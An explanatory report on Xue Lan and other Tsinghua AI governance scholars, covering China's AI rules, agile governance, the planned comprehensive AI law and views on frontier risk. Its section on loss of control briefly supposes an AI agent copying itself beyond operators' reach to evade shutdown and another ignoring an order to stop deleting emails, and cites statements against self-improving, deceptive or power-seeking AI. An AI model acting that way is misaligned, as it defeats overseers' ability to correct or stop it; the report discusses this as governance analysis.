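# Xue Lan and Tsinghua's AI governance scholars on frontier risk and Chinese law

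## Who are Xue Lan and his Tsinghua colleagues, and what AI law is China preparing?

Xue Lan is a Chinese scholar of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one of the country's best-known experts on governing artificial intelligence (AI). He heads the university's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) and chairs the national expert committee on AI governance. He has signed statements abroad warning that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. In China, he argues for "agile governance", in which regulators act early with limited rules, work with companies and revise the rules often. The Chinese government is preparing a comprehensive AI law, a single national statute that would rank above the separate rules it has issued since 2021. It is hard to tell whether Xue and his colleagues want that law to deal with catastrophic risk, partly because they sometimes speak as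 scholars and sometimes as interpreters of official policy.

### Xue Lan's career and posts

Xue holds a doctorate in engineering and public policy from Carnegie Mellon University. The Internet Governance Forum's *Mr. Lan Xue* lists his research areas as global governance, crisis management, and science, technology and innovation policy. Crisis management here means the study of how governments prepare for and respond to emergencies, so he came to AI with an interest in large, unlikely harms as well as in industrial policy. Between 2000 and 2018 he rose from deputy dean to dean of Tsinghua's School of Public Policy and Management, according to Fudan University's short profile *Xue Lan* (2026).

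Four of his current roles bear on AI policy, and they allow him to do quite different things. As dean of Schwarzman College, he runs a master's programme that draws about 80 percent of its students from outside China. The job gives him foreign contacts and a foreign audience, but no part in Chinese rule-making. As dean of I-AIIG, he can choose what the institute studies, send recommendations to the government and convene conferences. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reports that the institute has done all three, and that frontier AI risk has been on the agenda of its international meetings. He still held both deanships in November 2026, when the Chinese business newspaper 21世纪经济报道 interviewed him after the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen (*专访薛澜*, 2026).

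Xue works more closely with government through the National Expert Committee on New Generation AI Governance, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. He chaired the committee in 2021, when it published a set of ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. The norms are guidance rather than law.

Singer and colleagues call him an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. The formal State Council role that Fudan University lists for him is convener of its appraisal panel for public administration as an academic discipline, which concerns universities. His influence with the cabinet therefore seems to rest on his reputation and on people asking for his opinion, rather than on a formal AI role.

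None of these posts gives Xue the power to make law. He can present arguments to the bodies that make it, but they can ignore him. The National People's Congress and its Standing Committee pass statutes. The State Council issues regulations and submits bills, and ministries write the lower-ranking rules that govern most AI products today.

### The colleagues

Liang Zheng, deputy dean of I-AIIG, is also a public policy scholar and works on how China regulates AI at home. Xiao Qian works at Tsinghua on AI and international security, including dialogue with foreign experts.

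Two computer scientists on its academic committee give I-AIIG technical authority. Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and leads Tsinghua's College of AI. He is a main convener of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings where Chinese and Western scientists have issued joint statements warning about advanced AI. Xue signed two of the first three. Zhang Yaqin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, leads Tsinghua's research institute for the AI industry and was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*, an evidence review commissioned by the British government.

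Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. The center has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led work on a set of AI principles, including one that AI should be safe and controllable.

All of them work in a university system tied to the state. Singer and colleagues describe Chinese academics as main channels for policy ideas, often with direct access to senior leaders, and add that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials who keep research in line with national goals. A Tsinghua professor's proposal is therefore more likely to reach a ministry than most professors' proposals elsewhere. But when a Tsinghua professor repeats an official phrase, it is poor evidence of a personal view.

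### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Xue, Yao and Fu all helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that held its launch event in Paris in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. Britain and the United States had announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, whose tasks included testing advanced models, and other governments followed. The institutes' international network held its first meeting in San Francisco a year later. China was not among the ten initial members and had no official institute to send.

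DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project, lists eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
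- China Center for Information Industry Development

Tsinghua is the hub. The association's telephone number and address are at the university, and I-AIIG co-hosted the Paris launch.

CnAISDA's official status is unclear. Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", but Singer and colleagues could not determine which part of the government had supported it. They thought it might have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body. As of June 2025 they found no sign of dedicated staff, research teams or a budget. The British institute, by comparison, had started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. Some of CnAISDA's members test AI models on their own, but the association mainly represents China in talks abroad.

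Singer and colleagues suspect that Beijing backs the association mostly to get a place in those talks. The launch document is consistent with this. It calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, which is strong language for a Chinese institution, but it presents its proposals as international cooperation and makes no request about Chinese legislation. The association's name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

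### Frontier risk and loss of control

Frontier risk is the danger of very large harm from the most capable AI models, including help with weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control. For example, someone who intends harm but has no laboratory training could produce a dangerous pathogen with a model coaching them through the process.

Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. For example, operators might order an AI agent to shut down after it has already copied itself to computers they cannot reach, where it carries on with its task. Xue co-authored a 2024 article in the journal *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems".

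The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is hard to translate because, as DigiChina points out, it means both "safety" and "security". Chinese officials used it for AI well before the current international debate about catastrophic risk began. A Chinese document that calls for AI *anquan* may refer to runaway systems, hacking, or politically unwelcome content, and readers can tell which only from the surrounding text.

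### How China regulates AI now

China has so far regulated AI one use at a time. In 2021 it introduced rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that selects which videos or products a user sees. In 2022 it added rules on "deep synthesis", which covers deepfakes, requiring providers to label synthetic content conspicuously. In 2023 seven government departments issued interim measures on generative AI, which produces text and images on request. Providers must assess the security of their services, and Singer and colleagues find that these assessments deal primarily with politically sensitive content. The regulators had first proposed a stricter text, but in the final version they asked for equal emphasis on development and safety.

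Since September 2025, AI-generated content has had to carry both a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata. *智能之治* (傅, 常 and 苏, 2026), a commentary on a Hunan news site, also cites interim measures on AI services that imitate human companions. Under these measures, regulators sort services by type and level of risk.

These instruments rank low in the legal order. Zeng Lin, a lawyer, told the *Procuratorate Daily* that because the 2023 measures are departmental rules rather than a statute, a court in a copyright case may use them when it reasons about a company's duty of care, but cannot treat them as the direct legal basis for finding infringement (钟, 2026, *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？*).

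One statute, the Cybersecurity Law, now mentions AI by name, under an amendment that took effect on 1 January 2026. The new article commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. It is a statement of policy and leaves developers' duties to other rules.

China's most specific domestic commitments on frontier risk are voluntary. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments drafted by an industry alliance that works under the industry ministry's guidance. In mid-2025, Singer and colleagues judged that the international engagement of Xue's circle had not yet produced substantive policy in China, particularly on rigorous safety evaluation of Chinese frontier models.

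### The official timetable of the comprehensive law

The State Council announced in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, that it would work towards a single AI law (DigiChina's *Forum*, 2023). Progress since then is easiest to follow through the annual work plans, where the State Council and the legislature list the laws they mean to prepare.

In its 2025 plan, the State Council promised only to "promote the legislative work for AI development". Its 2026 plan, published on 11 May, promised to "improve AI governance and accelerate comprehensive legislation for the sound development of AI". The new wording changed "promote" to "accelerate" and added "comprehensive". *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, by the journalist Phoebe Zhang, compared the two plans and called the new wording the most detailed that Chinese authorities had used about AI legislation. The cabinet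 also promised to speed up narrower legislation on data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply chains, which suggests that separate rules will keep multiplying alongside any general law. The general law's stated purpose is "sound development", which allows for safety provisions but does not guarantee them.

The legislature was more cautious. On the same day its Standing Committee, 全国人大常委会 (2026), released a plan with 15 bills carried over from earlier sessions and 19 bills due for a first reading. AI is in a third category, preparatory projects, for which the committee asks the bodies concerned to press on with research and drafting and says it will schedule a review as circumstances allow. The Standing Committee normally reads a bill three times before it votes, and a preparatory project is at least one stage away from a first reading. Xinhua's official English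 summary of the two plans, *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), does not list AI among the priorities.

Officials' remarks around that time fit the slower reading. Zhao Leji, who chairs the Standing Committee, told the annual session in March that the legislature would step up research on AI-related legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research, road traffic revisions* (2026). Three days later the justice minister, He Rong, also spoke of accelerating research, according to Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026). Neither gave a date for a draft.

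Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended the slow pace in a July interview with *Legal Daily* (法治日报), titled *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*. He said China's path is to legislate field by field first and write a unified law when conditions are ripe. He worried that a general law covering everything would end up as empty principles.

The planning commission then addressed the subject twice. On 31 July its spokesman, Jiang Yi, briefed reporters, and a technology news site covered the briefing in IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). According to the headline, the commission will speed up work on an "Artificial Intelligence Law". The remarks in the article are instead about systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, and the principle that people should direct the development of AI. The headline alone is weak evidence of a new commitment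 on the law.

In a firmer statement on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the commission's department for innovation and high technology, said China would speed up "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation and build the main pillars of a legal system for AI. Wang also promised safety standards and ethical norms covering the whole life cycle of AI systems. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), which reported the remarks, noted that China still had no unified national law on AI.

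Three days later the Standing Committee closed its autumn session. It adopted laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities. It also ratified the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body initiated by China and founded in Shanghai in July, less than four months earlier. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports no vote on an AI law. 法治日报's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026) lists the drafts that the committee's leaders discussed on 4 November, and none is an AI bill. The domestic AI law stayed in the preparatory category.

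As of early December 2026, the government had not published an official draft. The complete drafts that the public can read come from groups of scholars working on their own initiative.

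## What is agile governance, and how does it work in practice?

Agile governance is Xue's answer to the pacing problem, in which technology develops faster than the rules meant to govern it. He argues that AI will have changed by the time a thorough rule is ready. China's 2023 measures on generative AI are the best example of his approach in practice. Regulators proposed them within five months of ChatGPT's release and loosened them before they took effect.

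### The pacing problem

In *Agile Governance*, a June 2026 episode of the Sinica Podcast, Kaiser Kuo asked Xue why the problem has become so acute. Xue said that new frontier models are now sometimes released within weeks of each other. He added that AI reaches almost every part of daily life and the economy, while a technology such as biotechnology affects only certain sectors.

He then said that governments normally write a regulation by studying all the evidence, trying to leave no gaps, consulting experts and interested groups, and completing the formal procedure. With AI, he said, "the thing you're regulating has already changed" by the end of that process.

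This happened to China's rules on deep synthesis. Regulators published a draft in January 2022 and the final text on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT (Sheehan 2023, *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*). The rules technically covered most generative AI, but by the following April the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, had drafted new measures that focused more on text and training data.

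Regulators who act early can't foresee a technology's risks, but if they wait until the risks are clear, the technology is harder to change. Several Chinese experts who spoke to 钟 referred to this problem, known as the "Collingridge dilemma". Agile governance tries to get around it by keeping early rules small, so that a mistaken one does limited damage.

Xue sees rules more as an aid to new technology than as a brake on it. In a speech on the social use of AI, he compared AI with the car, which became mass transport only as roads, insurance, driver's licences and traffic lights developed around it (Xue, 2026, *Xue Lan on AI Governance*). Those institutions took decades to develop. But in a July interview, he told *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that a new technology can now arrive "like a tsunami" (translated by Pekingnology, 2026).

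### Three elements

Xue's first element is a change of mindset, in which regulators move fast instead of trying to make rules comprehensive and exact. Xue distinguishes this from deregulation because he still wants to "achieve the function of governance", but by quicker means. According to an April 2026 China Daily article, Chinese regulators similarly stepped in when particular uses of AI, such as recommendation algorithms, began to cause public concern, instead of trying to regulate AI in the abstract. Such rules usually follow a visible problem, which is a weakness if the first serious harm cannot be undone.

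Xue has not said how much thoroughness a regulator should give up. In the *People's Daily* interview he said that making a regulatory framework or a law "must be rigorous, cautious, and deliberate", even though this makes governance lag. He also praised China for introducing rules quickly when a problem emerges.

The second element is partnership between regulators and companies, which Xue says usually play "cat and mouse". In a spring 2024 speech reported by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), he argued that they should work together because they suffer from "mutual ignorance". Firms may not know what worries the government, and the government may not know what risks a new technology brings. He also encouraged companies to regulate themselves, and pointed to civil aviation and nuclear power as industries to learn from.

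The danger of partnership is that firms may use it to argue for lighter rules. In 2024 I-AIIG published a draft paper with Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers. *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (I-AIIG and Alibaba, 2024) argues that only the people who build and deploy generative AI can see its risks directly. It also warns against "premature" regulation that treats possible risks as if they had already occurred. Two of its four authors worked for Alibaba, and Liang Zheng and Xiao Qian reviewed the text. The first argument is reasonable, since developers do see problems first, but Alibaba had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

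The third element is a preference for light, targeted tools. In his 2026 speech, Xue listed auditing, certification and regulatory sandboxes among the institutions AI needs. A sandbox lets a company test a product under supervision, usually on a limited scale and with some rules relaxed. China's 15th Five-Year Plan also proposes exploring sandboxes, along with "trigger-based" supervision, according to 傅, 常 and 苏. Under trigger-based supervision, officials generally intervene only once a predefined warning sign appears.

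China has so far relied more on binding rules than the third element suggests. Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025) analysed Chinese policy texts on AI from 2017 to 2024 in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* and found that "hard" legal regulation dominated, with too few softer constraints. Their finding suggests that the third element is partly a proposal for reform. It does not show that Chinese regulation is heavy, because a binding rule can still be narrow and easy to follow.

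### From a general idea to a toolbox

*Agile Governance*, a 2018 World Economic Forum white paper on policymaking for new technologies, used the term before Xue adopted it. Xue and Zhao Jing, a fellow public policy scholar, developed the idea for Chinese readers in a 2019 paper on regulating emerging industries. In June of that year the national expert committee on AI governance made "agile governance" one of its eight principles.

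The Chinese government already had a related phrase, "inclusive and prudent" regulation. It appears in a national regulation on the business environment that took effect in January 2020, as Liu Quan points out in the law journal article *数字经济视域下包容审慎监管的法治逻辑* (2022). Under this approach, regulators give new industries time and room for trial and error, and intervene in proportion to the public risk. Because the two ideas overlap, an official who praises flexible regulation may not be following Xue. The word "agile" has spread too. China Daily's *Agility key to effective artificial intelligence governance* (2026) carried an interview on the subject with Wang Jiangping, a former vice minister of industry.

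By 2024 Xue thought the idea needed more practical content. Xue, Jia Kai and Zhao Jing (2024), in *人工智能敏捷治理实践*, wrote that agility had become a consensus but that regulators still lacked guidance on how to achieve it. Government departments work through a hierarchy, they argued, and are poorly suited to handling uncertainty. Their solution is to classify first:

1. The regulator looks at the characteristics of an AI industry, including how its businesses develop and how its technology changes, and uses them to decide what type of case it is.
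2. It then turns to the set of policy tools matched to that type and chooses a combination.

Officials would therefore not have to design a response to each new product from scratch. Under this method, two products built on the same model could also face different rules because they belong to different industries.

Two examples from China's existing rules, neither taken from the paper, show how regulators can match tools to uses. Recommendation algorithms raised concerns mainly about control over news and the treatment of workers and consumers, so regulators required developers to file details of their algorithms and gave users the right to switch recommendations off. Services that imitate human companions raise concerns about emotional dependence. Providers must watch for signs of addiction and may not offer virtual partners or relatives to minors, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide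 *Artificial Intelligence in China*.

Regulators reuse some of their tools. Sheehan singles out the algorithm registry, a government database that regulators created for recommendation algorithms and then used for deep synthesis and generative AI. Developers use it to report, among other things, which datasets they trained on. Reusing the registry saves regulators time and gives them some of the technical information that Xue says they lack.

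### The 2023 measures on generative AI

The Cyberspace Administration published its draft measures on 11 April 2023 and asked for comments. The most difficult requirement was that both the training data and the content a model generated be "true and accurate", which Sheehan called "a potentially insurmountable hurdle" for chatbots.

A chatbot generates answers from statistical patterns in text, and it can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. In 2024, Xue gave the example that ChatGPT, when asked for the words of Tsinghua's anthem, may invent an answer that confuses Tsinghua with Peking University. No developer could promise that its chatbot would never make such errors, so a strict reading of the draft would have kept every chatbot off the market.

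Regulators issued the final measures in July, and they took effect on 15 August. The main changes were these:

| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of answers | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that the data are true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to improve the quality of the data |
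| Security assessment | Needed before any service opens to the public | Needed only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Research and in-house use | No explicit exemption | Exempt, as long as the public in China cannot use the service |
| Prohibited output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months, for example by retraining the model | Providers must act promptly, correct the model and report the case, with no fixed deadline |

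The changes to accuracy and training data matter most, because the final text requires companies to make an effort where the draft required them to achieve a result. A company whose chatbot makes a mistake has not automatically broken the rule, but it may have to show that it took reasonable steps. Research and in-house use are exempt, so a laboratory can develop a model, or a factory can use one internally, without meeting duties written for public services.

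The regulators relaxed a duty that the technology could not meet but kept the political controls. The final measures still prohibit content that endangers national security or the socialist system, and services that could influence public opinion must still file with the authorities.

This fits Xue's idea in several respects. The regulators acted within months, limited the rules to one kind of AI, and softened their first draft when it proved unworkable. They also called the measures "interim", signaling that they expect to revise them. Softening a draft after consultation is normal in many countries, however, so the speed and the interim status are better evidence of agility than the softening.

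Regulators have a weaker record of revising rules after issuing them. DLA Piper's guide still describes the 2023 measures as the basic rules for generative AI and lists no amended version. Regulators have instead added new instruments, including labelling rules and national standards. These additions keep the system up to date, but adding instruments is different from revising an existing rule in light of experience.

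It is also unclear how much influence Xue had on the final text. Sheehan names I-AIIG as one of the think tanks that contribute ideas to Chinese rule-making. Companies and other scholars had their own reasons to oppose the accuracy duty, and the government wanted a domestic AI industry that could compete with the American one.

### Does the 2021 crackdown contradict the idea of partnership?

In 2021 the Chinese government moved abruptly against the country's largest technology companies. The market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April for abusing its dominant position. In July the Cyberspace Administration ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, days after the company had listed in New York. A company cannot easily treat a regulator as a partner if the regulator can halt its business at short notice.

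The crackdown also affected AI regulation directly. Sheehan reports that while it was under way, the authorities added provisions against anti-competitive practices and excessive price discrimination to the recommendation-algorithm rules, which were among China's first targeted AI rules.

Xue's public remarks suggest a partial defence. In a short interview about the 2021 ethical norms, published by his own college, Tsinghua's Schwarzman College, he said that small problems with a new technology can build up, if ignored, until the whole of society turns against it. By that reasoning, the crackdown would be a result of regulators waiting too long, and earlier, smaller rules might have made it unnecessary.

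He also accepts that partnership is not yet the norm. In a television conversation in August 2026, he was still calling for an end to the cat-and-mouse relationship, according to a summary by the business news outlet Yicai (2026), *AI狂飙，如何踩住"刹车"？*. In his 2024 speech he said that Chinese investors in AI were short-sighted, partly because they worried about unstable capital-market policies. He did not link that worry to the crackdown, but sudden state action causes that kind of damage.

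Even with this defence, Xue's version of partnership depends on regulators choosing to restrain themselves, and he has proposed no rule that would require them to. Companies that share information about their models cannot be sure how officials will use it if the political mood changes.

### Do flexible rules leave companies unsure what is allowed?

Companies find it harder to plan around a rule that regulators may soon revise. Vague wording also makes planning harder. A duty to take "effective measures" is more realistic than a duty of perfect accuracy, but a developer cannot tell from the words alone how much testing is enough. Liu Quan likewise warns that the flexibility of "inclusive and prudent" regulation easily creates uncertainty. He recommends more open decision-making, formal trials, protection for honest mistakes and stronger oversight of the regulators.

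Xue responds that governance should provide clarity as well as speed. In the interview about the ethical norms, he said the norms gave companies a fairly clear standard, and in 2024 he asked for a framework that was "predictable" as well as agile. Liang told CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster, that without a red line, the risk to the industry's development "is greater".

Both make a persuasive case for having some rules, but they offer less on the harder case of rules that change often. China has handled changing rules mainly through technical standards. One national standard from 2025 sets security requirements for training data and models and describes how to file with the authorities. Such standards give companies more precise instructions, but each one also makes the system more burdensome.

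Early filings suggest that many firms could manage the uncertainty. The paper by I-AIIG and Alibaba counts 117 completed model filings by April 2024, less than eight months after the measures took effect. That figure leaves out any company that delayed a product or gave up.

### Comparison with the European Union

The European Union began with a single statute, the AI Act, adopted in 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk and requires strict checks on high-risk ones before they reach the market. Even this law had to adapt to changing conditions. According to the I-AIIG and Alibaba paper, legislators relaxed it late in the negotiations, under pressure from France and Germany, and dealt with large models separately.

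An EU amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's most demanding duties, those for high-risk systems, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Xue could fairly cite this as an example of the pacing problem, because the duties will take effect more than three years after the Act was adopted. The delay also shows that legislators can revise a comprehensive law, though slowly.

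Zhi Zhenfeng, who is outside Xue's circle, also defended China's preference for separate rules in his Legal Daily interview, arguing that they are more precise because AI's uses differ so much between industries. A cooperative style of regulation is not unique to China. In *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管* (2025), Peking University legal scholars Ling Bin and Ma Runyi call the EU's approach "parental" and find "partner-type" regulation in both China and Britain.

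The European approach is easier for a company to follow in one respect, because most of the AI-specific duties are in one document, with dates attached. In China, a company has to keep watching for new documents. DLA Piper's guide lists six new national documents on AI between April and July 2026, two of them drafts, on subjects including ethics reviews, virtual avatars and the deployment of AI agents.

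## How do they weigh catastrophic risk against development?

Xue considers loss of control the most worrying danger from AI, and he has said so to both Chinese and foreign readers. He does not conclude that China should slow down. He usually treats safety rules as something a society needs before it can use AI widely, so he seldom has to choose between safety and growth. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin took a harder line by signing a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities.

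### Three classes of risk

Xue gave his clearest account of AI's dangers in his interview with *People's Daily*, which the newspaper published at the end of July 2026. He had just visited the exhibition at WAIC, the World Artificial Intelligence Conference held each year in Shanghai. In the translation by Pekingnology (2026), he sorts the risks into three classes:

- misuse, in which people use AI to do harm
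- loss of control, which he called "the most concerning one"
- systemic risk, meaning AI's effects on different parts of society

He said that misuse and loss of control had "already begun to emerge", while systemic effects were only starting to appear because society had not yet adopted AI on a large scale. He gave no example of loss of control, so it is unclear how serious an event he had in mind. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from the university's security center, found no established definition of AI "loss of control" in Chinese writing. The glossary gives the term two dimensions: a system stops behaving as its rules or users require, or people lose the ability to steer it. Under a definition this broad, an AI agent that ignores an order to stop deleting emails already counts as a minor case.

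Xue's categories of risk closely match those in the *International AI Safety Report*, which IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* summarises as malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In that scheme, malfunctions include both ordinary unreliability and possible loss of control. Of these two, Xue mentioned only loss of control, which gives it more prominence.

When the interviewer suggested that a partnership with AI might mean recognising it as an agent, Xue replied that in his "own view" humanity must keep ultimate control. He presented this as a personal opinion, but it was also official policy. President Xi Jinping had told WAIC on 17 July that AI must always be under human control. MIRI, an American research group, quotes Xi in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of quotations chosen to show that China is willing to cooperate.

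Xue was more specific about self-improvement. He described a cycle in which AI develops itself without human engineers, so that nobody could know how capable it would become. "That is a stage that must be avoided," he said. He had already taken this position in March 2024, when he signed a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing. As summarised in IDAIS's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the statement called for a ban on developing systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction.

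It is hard to say when a company would cross Xue's line, because AI research can be automated gradually and Xue has not said how much automation is too much. A laboratory could hand almost all of the work to AI and still keep a few engineers involved.

Xue also brought up a pause himself, saying that more and more people in the industry were asking whether it was time for one. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, he described the danger of self-improvement, which is a reason to want a pause, but did not say whether one was feasible or whether he supported it.

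### The Capitol Hill meeting

Xue had spoken to a very different audience three months earlier. On the evening of 29 April, Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, held a public discussion at the Capitol on AI's risk to humanity's survival. Xue joined online at 7 a.m. on 30 April, China time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). The other speakers were Max Tegmark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Zeng Yi, who heads a Beijing institute for AI safety. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reported that Sanders wanted the United States and China to cooperate, while both main American parties treated AI as a race between the two countries.

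Two accounts of the meeting make Xue sound more alarmed than he was. Tsinghua I-AIIG's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that the four experts "converged" on the view that uncontrollable AI was a plausible outcome. Broadband Breakfast wrote that all four thought prominent warnings were not overstated, including the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

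The transcript in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* supports this only for the other three speakers. Sanders asked them about extinction, but he asked Xue whether the world had come together effectively to address the threat. Xue said that efforts so far were "not enough and not very effective". He gave three reasons: the uncertainty of the risks, the pacing problem, and geopolitics, which keeps the major AI countries apart. He offered no probability of catastrophe. The only scenario he called "frightening" was one of unequal development, in which a few countries and companies have the most powerful tools and everyone else has nothing.

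When asked what China was doing about AI's risks, Xue said it was trying to balance innovation and safety. He described agile governance and China's existing rules, and mentioned voluntary company commitments that he had helped to organise at WAIC in 2025. He admitted that the system still had "weaknesses and problems".

He also rejected the idea of an AI race between the two countries and proposed "safe zones" where they could work together, with safety as an obvious candidate. He argued that "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe". The argument is persuasive for a pathogen or a runaway system, which would not stop at a border. It applies less well to an ordinary cyberattack, because one country may gain from another's weakness.

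I-AIIG later published its own version of his answers, *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). In the transcript, he calls AI a change "we must learn how to cope with", but the institute's version changes "cope with" to "embrace". It also leaves out his opening remark that China recognises the risks of AI, though it is more specific elsewhere, changing "protocols" to "protocols for emergencies". The differences may come from his prepared notes, and they are too small to show that the institute wanted to play down the danger.

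### The "second half" of AI

Xue named no catastrophic risk in his speech on the digital economy, which came out on 30 July, around the same time as the *People's Daily* interview. He discussed why AI has spread through the economy more slowly than its capabilities would suggest. He argued that the main task in the first half of AI's development was to improve the technology, and that the second half is about applying it.

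He criticises "technological determinism", here the belief that better models will produce growth on their own. He said that successful large-scale adoption is still rare outside a few sectors, and that many companies have earned far less from AI than they expected. For example, he said, officials in California once told his research group that self-driving lorries were ready for long-haul freight, but that they did not expect quick adoption because the drivers' unions strongly opposed it. In medicine, AI systems can read scans well, but it is still unclear who is responsible for a mistake.

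He concluded that society has to support AI with physical infrastructure such as data centres and power supply, institutions that settle liability and check safety, and organisations and a culture that can use it. He thinks four strengths will decide who gains a long-term advantage in AI, and public trust is one of them. He considers China fortunate here because its public is broadly positive about the technology.

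Xue's main comparison is between AI and the car. For a decade or two after Karl Benz built his prototype, cars were expensive amusements for the rich. That changed between about 1910 and 1945, when Ford cut the price of the Model T from $850 to $300 and lenders helped families buy cars. Xue said that road transport could not have lasted if unskilled drivers had kept crashing, so traffic rules had to develop too. He thinks today's large language models may be at the same stage as the early engines.

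On this analogy, safety rules increase the use of a technology. Traffic laws allowed far more cars on the road than people would otherwise have tolerated. Similarly, a hospital that would refuse an unaudited diagnostic system might buy one if an independent body had checked it and the law made clear who pays for errors.

This argument is good for frequent, visible failures but less persuasive for catastrophes. Traffic rules improved because societies survived each accident and learned from it, but loss of control might allow no second attempt. Customer pressure is also weaker, since a hospital has every reason to demand accurate diagnoses but little reason to pay for safeguards that stop a stranger from using the same model to design a pathogen.

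Yao and Zhang have signed a statement that partly closes this gap. It came from an IDAIS meeting in London in April 2026, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (2026) published the full text. The signatories point out that Chernobyl devastated the nuclear industry worldwide and still harms its reputation, although modern reactors are much safer. They argue that a serious AI disaster would likewise destroy public trust and waste the technology's benefits. If so, a country that wants growth from AI should also pay to prevent rare disasters. In his speech, Xue values trust highly but does not draw this conclusion.

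### The October essay

Xue brought safety and development together in an essay on global AI governance, *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026), which a Shandong broadcaster's news app published on 8 October. "Safety is the precondition of development," he wrote. He named the dangers he wants countries to address jointly:

- the use of AI to design chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- AI-driven attacks on critical infrastructure
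- loss of control

In the essay, he presents Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, as a warning, whereas in his July speech he had cited it only as an example of rapid progress. He wrote that such models can already find cybersecurity vulnerabilities on a large scale by themselves, and that the shortage of shared safety tools is therefore no longer an academic matter but one of survival.

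The essay's middle section explains official policy, setting out Xi's WAIC speech and praising it as a systematic answer to the world's concerns. The proposals that follow are better evidence of what Xue himself wants, although they too begin from the official principle of human control.

One of Xue's proposals is that countries recognise each other's safety tests. He wrote that they now evaluate frontier models by separate methods, so their results can't be compared. Instead, a laboratory in one country would test a model by an agreed method, and other countries would accept the result without repeating the test. Xue wants WAICO to work on this, and he thinks its first specialised working groups should deal with the dangers on his list. He believes there is wide agreement on testing and that its political sensitivity is manageable. But governments would also have to agree on what counts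 as a dangerous result, which could be harder than agreeing on a method.

The other proposal concerns China and the United States, whose leaders had agreed in May to begin a government dialogue on AI. Xue expected the first round to prioritize a system for the two governments to notify each other of risks in frontier models. He called it technical and non-political but said it could create the most basic strategic trust. He did not say what would trigger a notice or how much it would contain. These details are politically sensitive because a government that reports a dangerous capability also tells its rival what its companies' models can do.

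Alongside these proposals, Xue accused some countries of stretching "national security" to justify export controls and exclusive technology alliances, and said that China opposes blockades imposed in the name of safety. Governments can use security as a pretext for protecting their industries, but two of the dangers on his own list, weapons and attacks on infrastructure, are national security problems. He did not say how to tell a justified restriction from a pretext.

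The essay also leaves a conflict between safety and development unresolved. Xue wants China to share high-quality open models with developing countries, partly so that they can build applications in their own languages. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy and modify it, and nobody can recall it. The London statement signed by Yao and Zhang warns about this and calls for testing before release, with delays where necessary. Xue's essay sets no such conditions for releasing the most capable open models.

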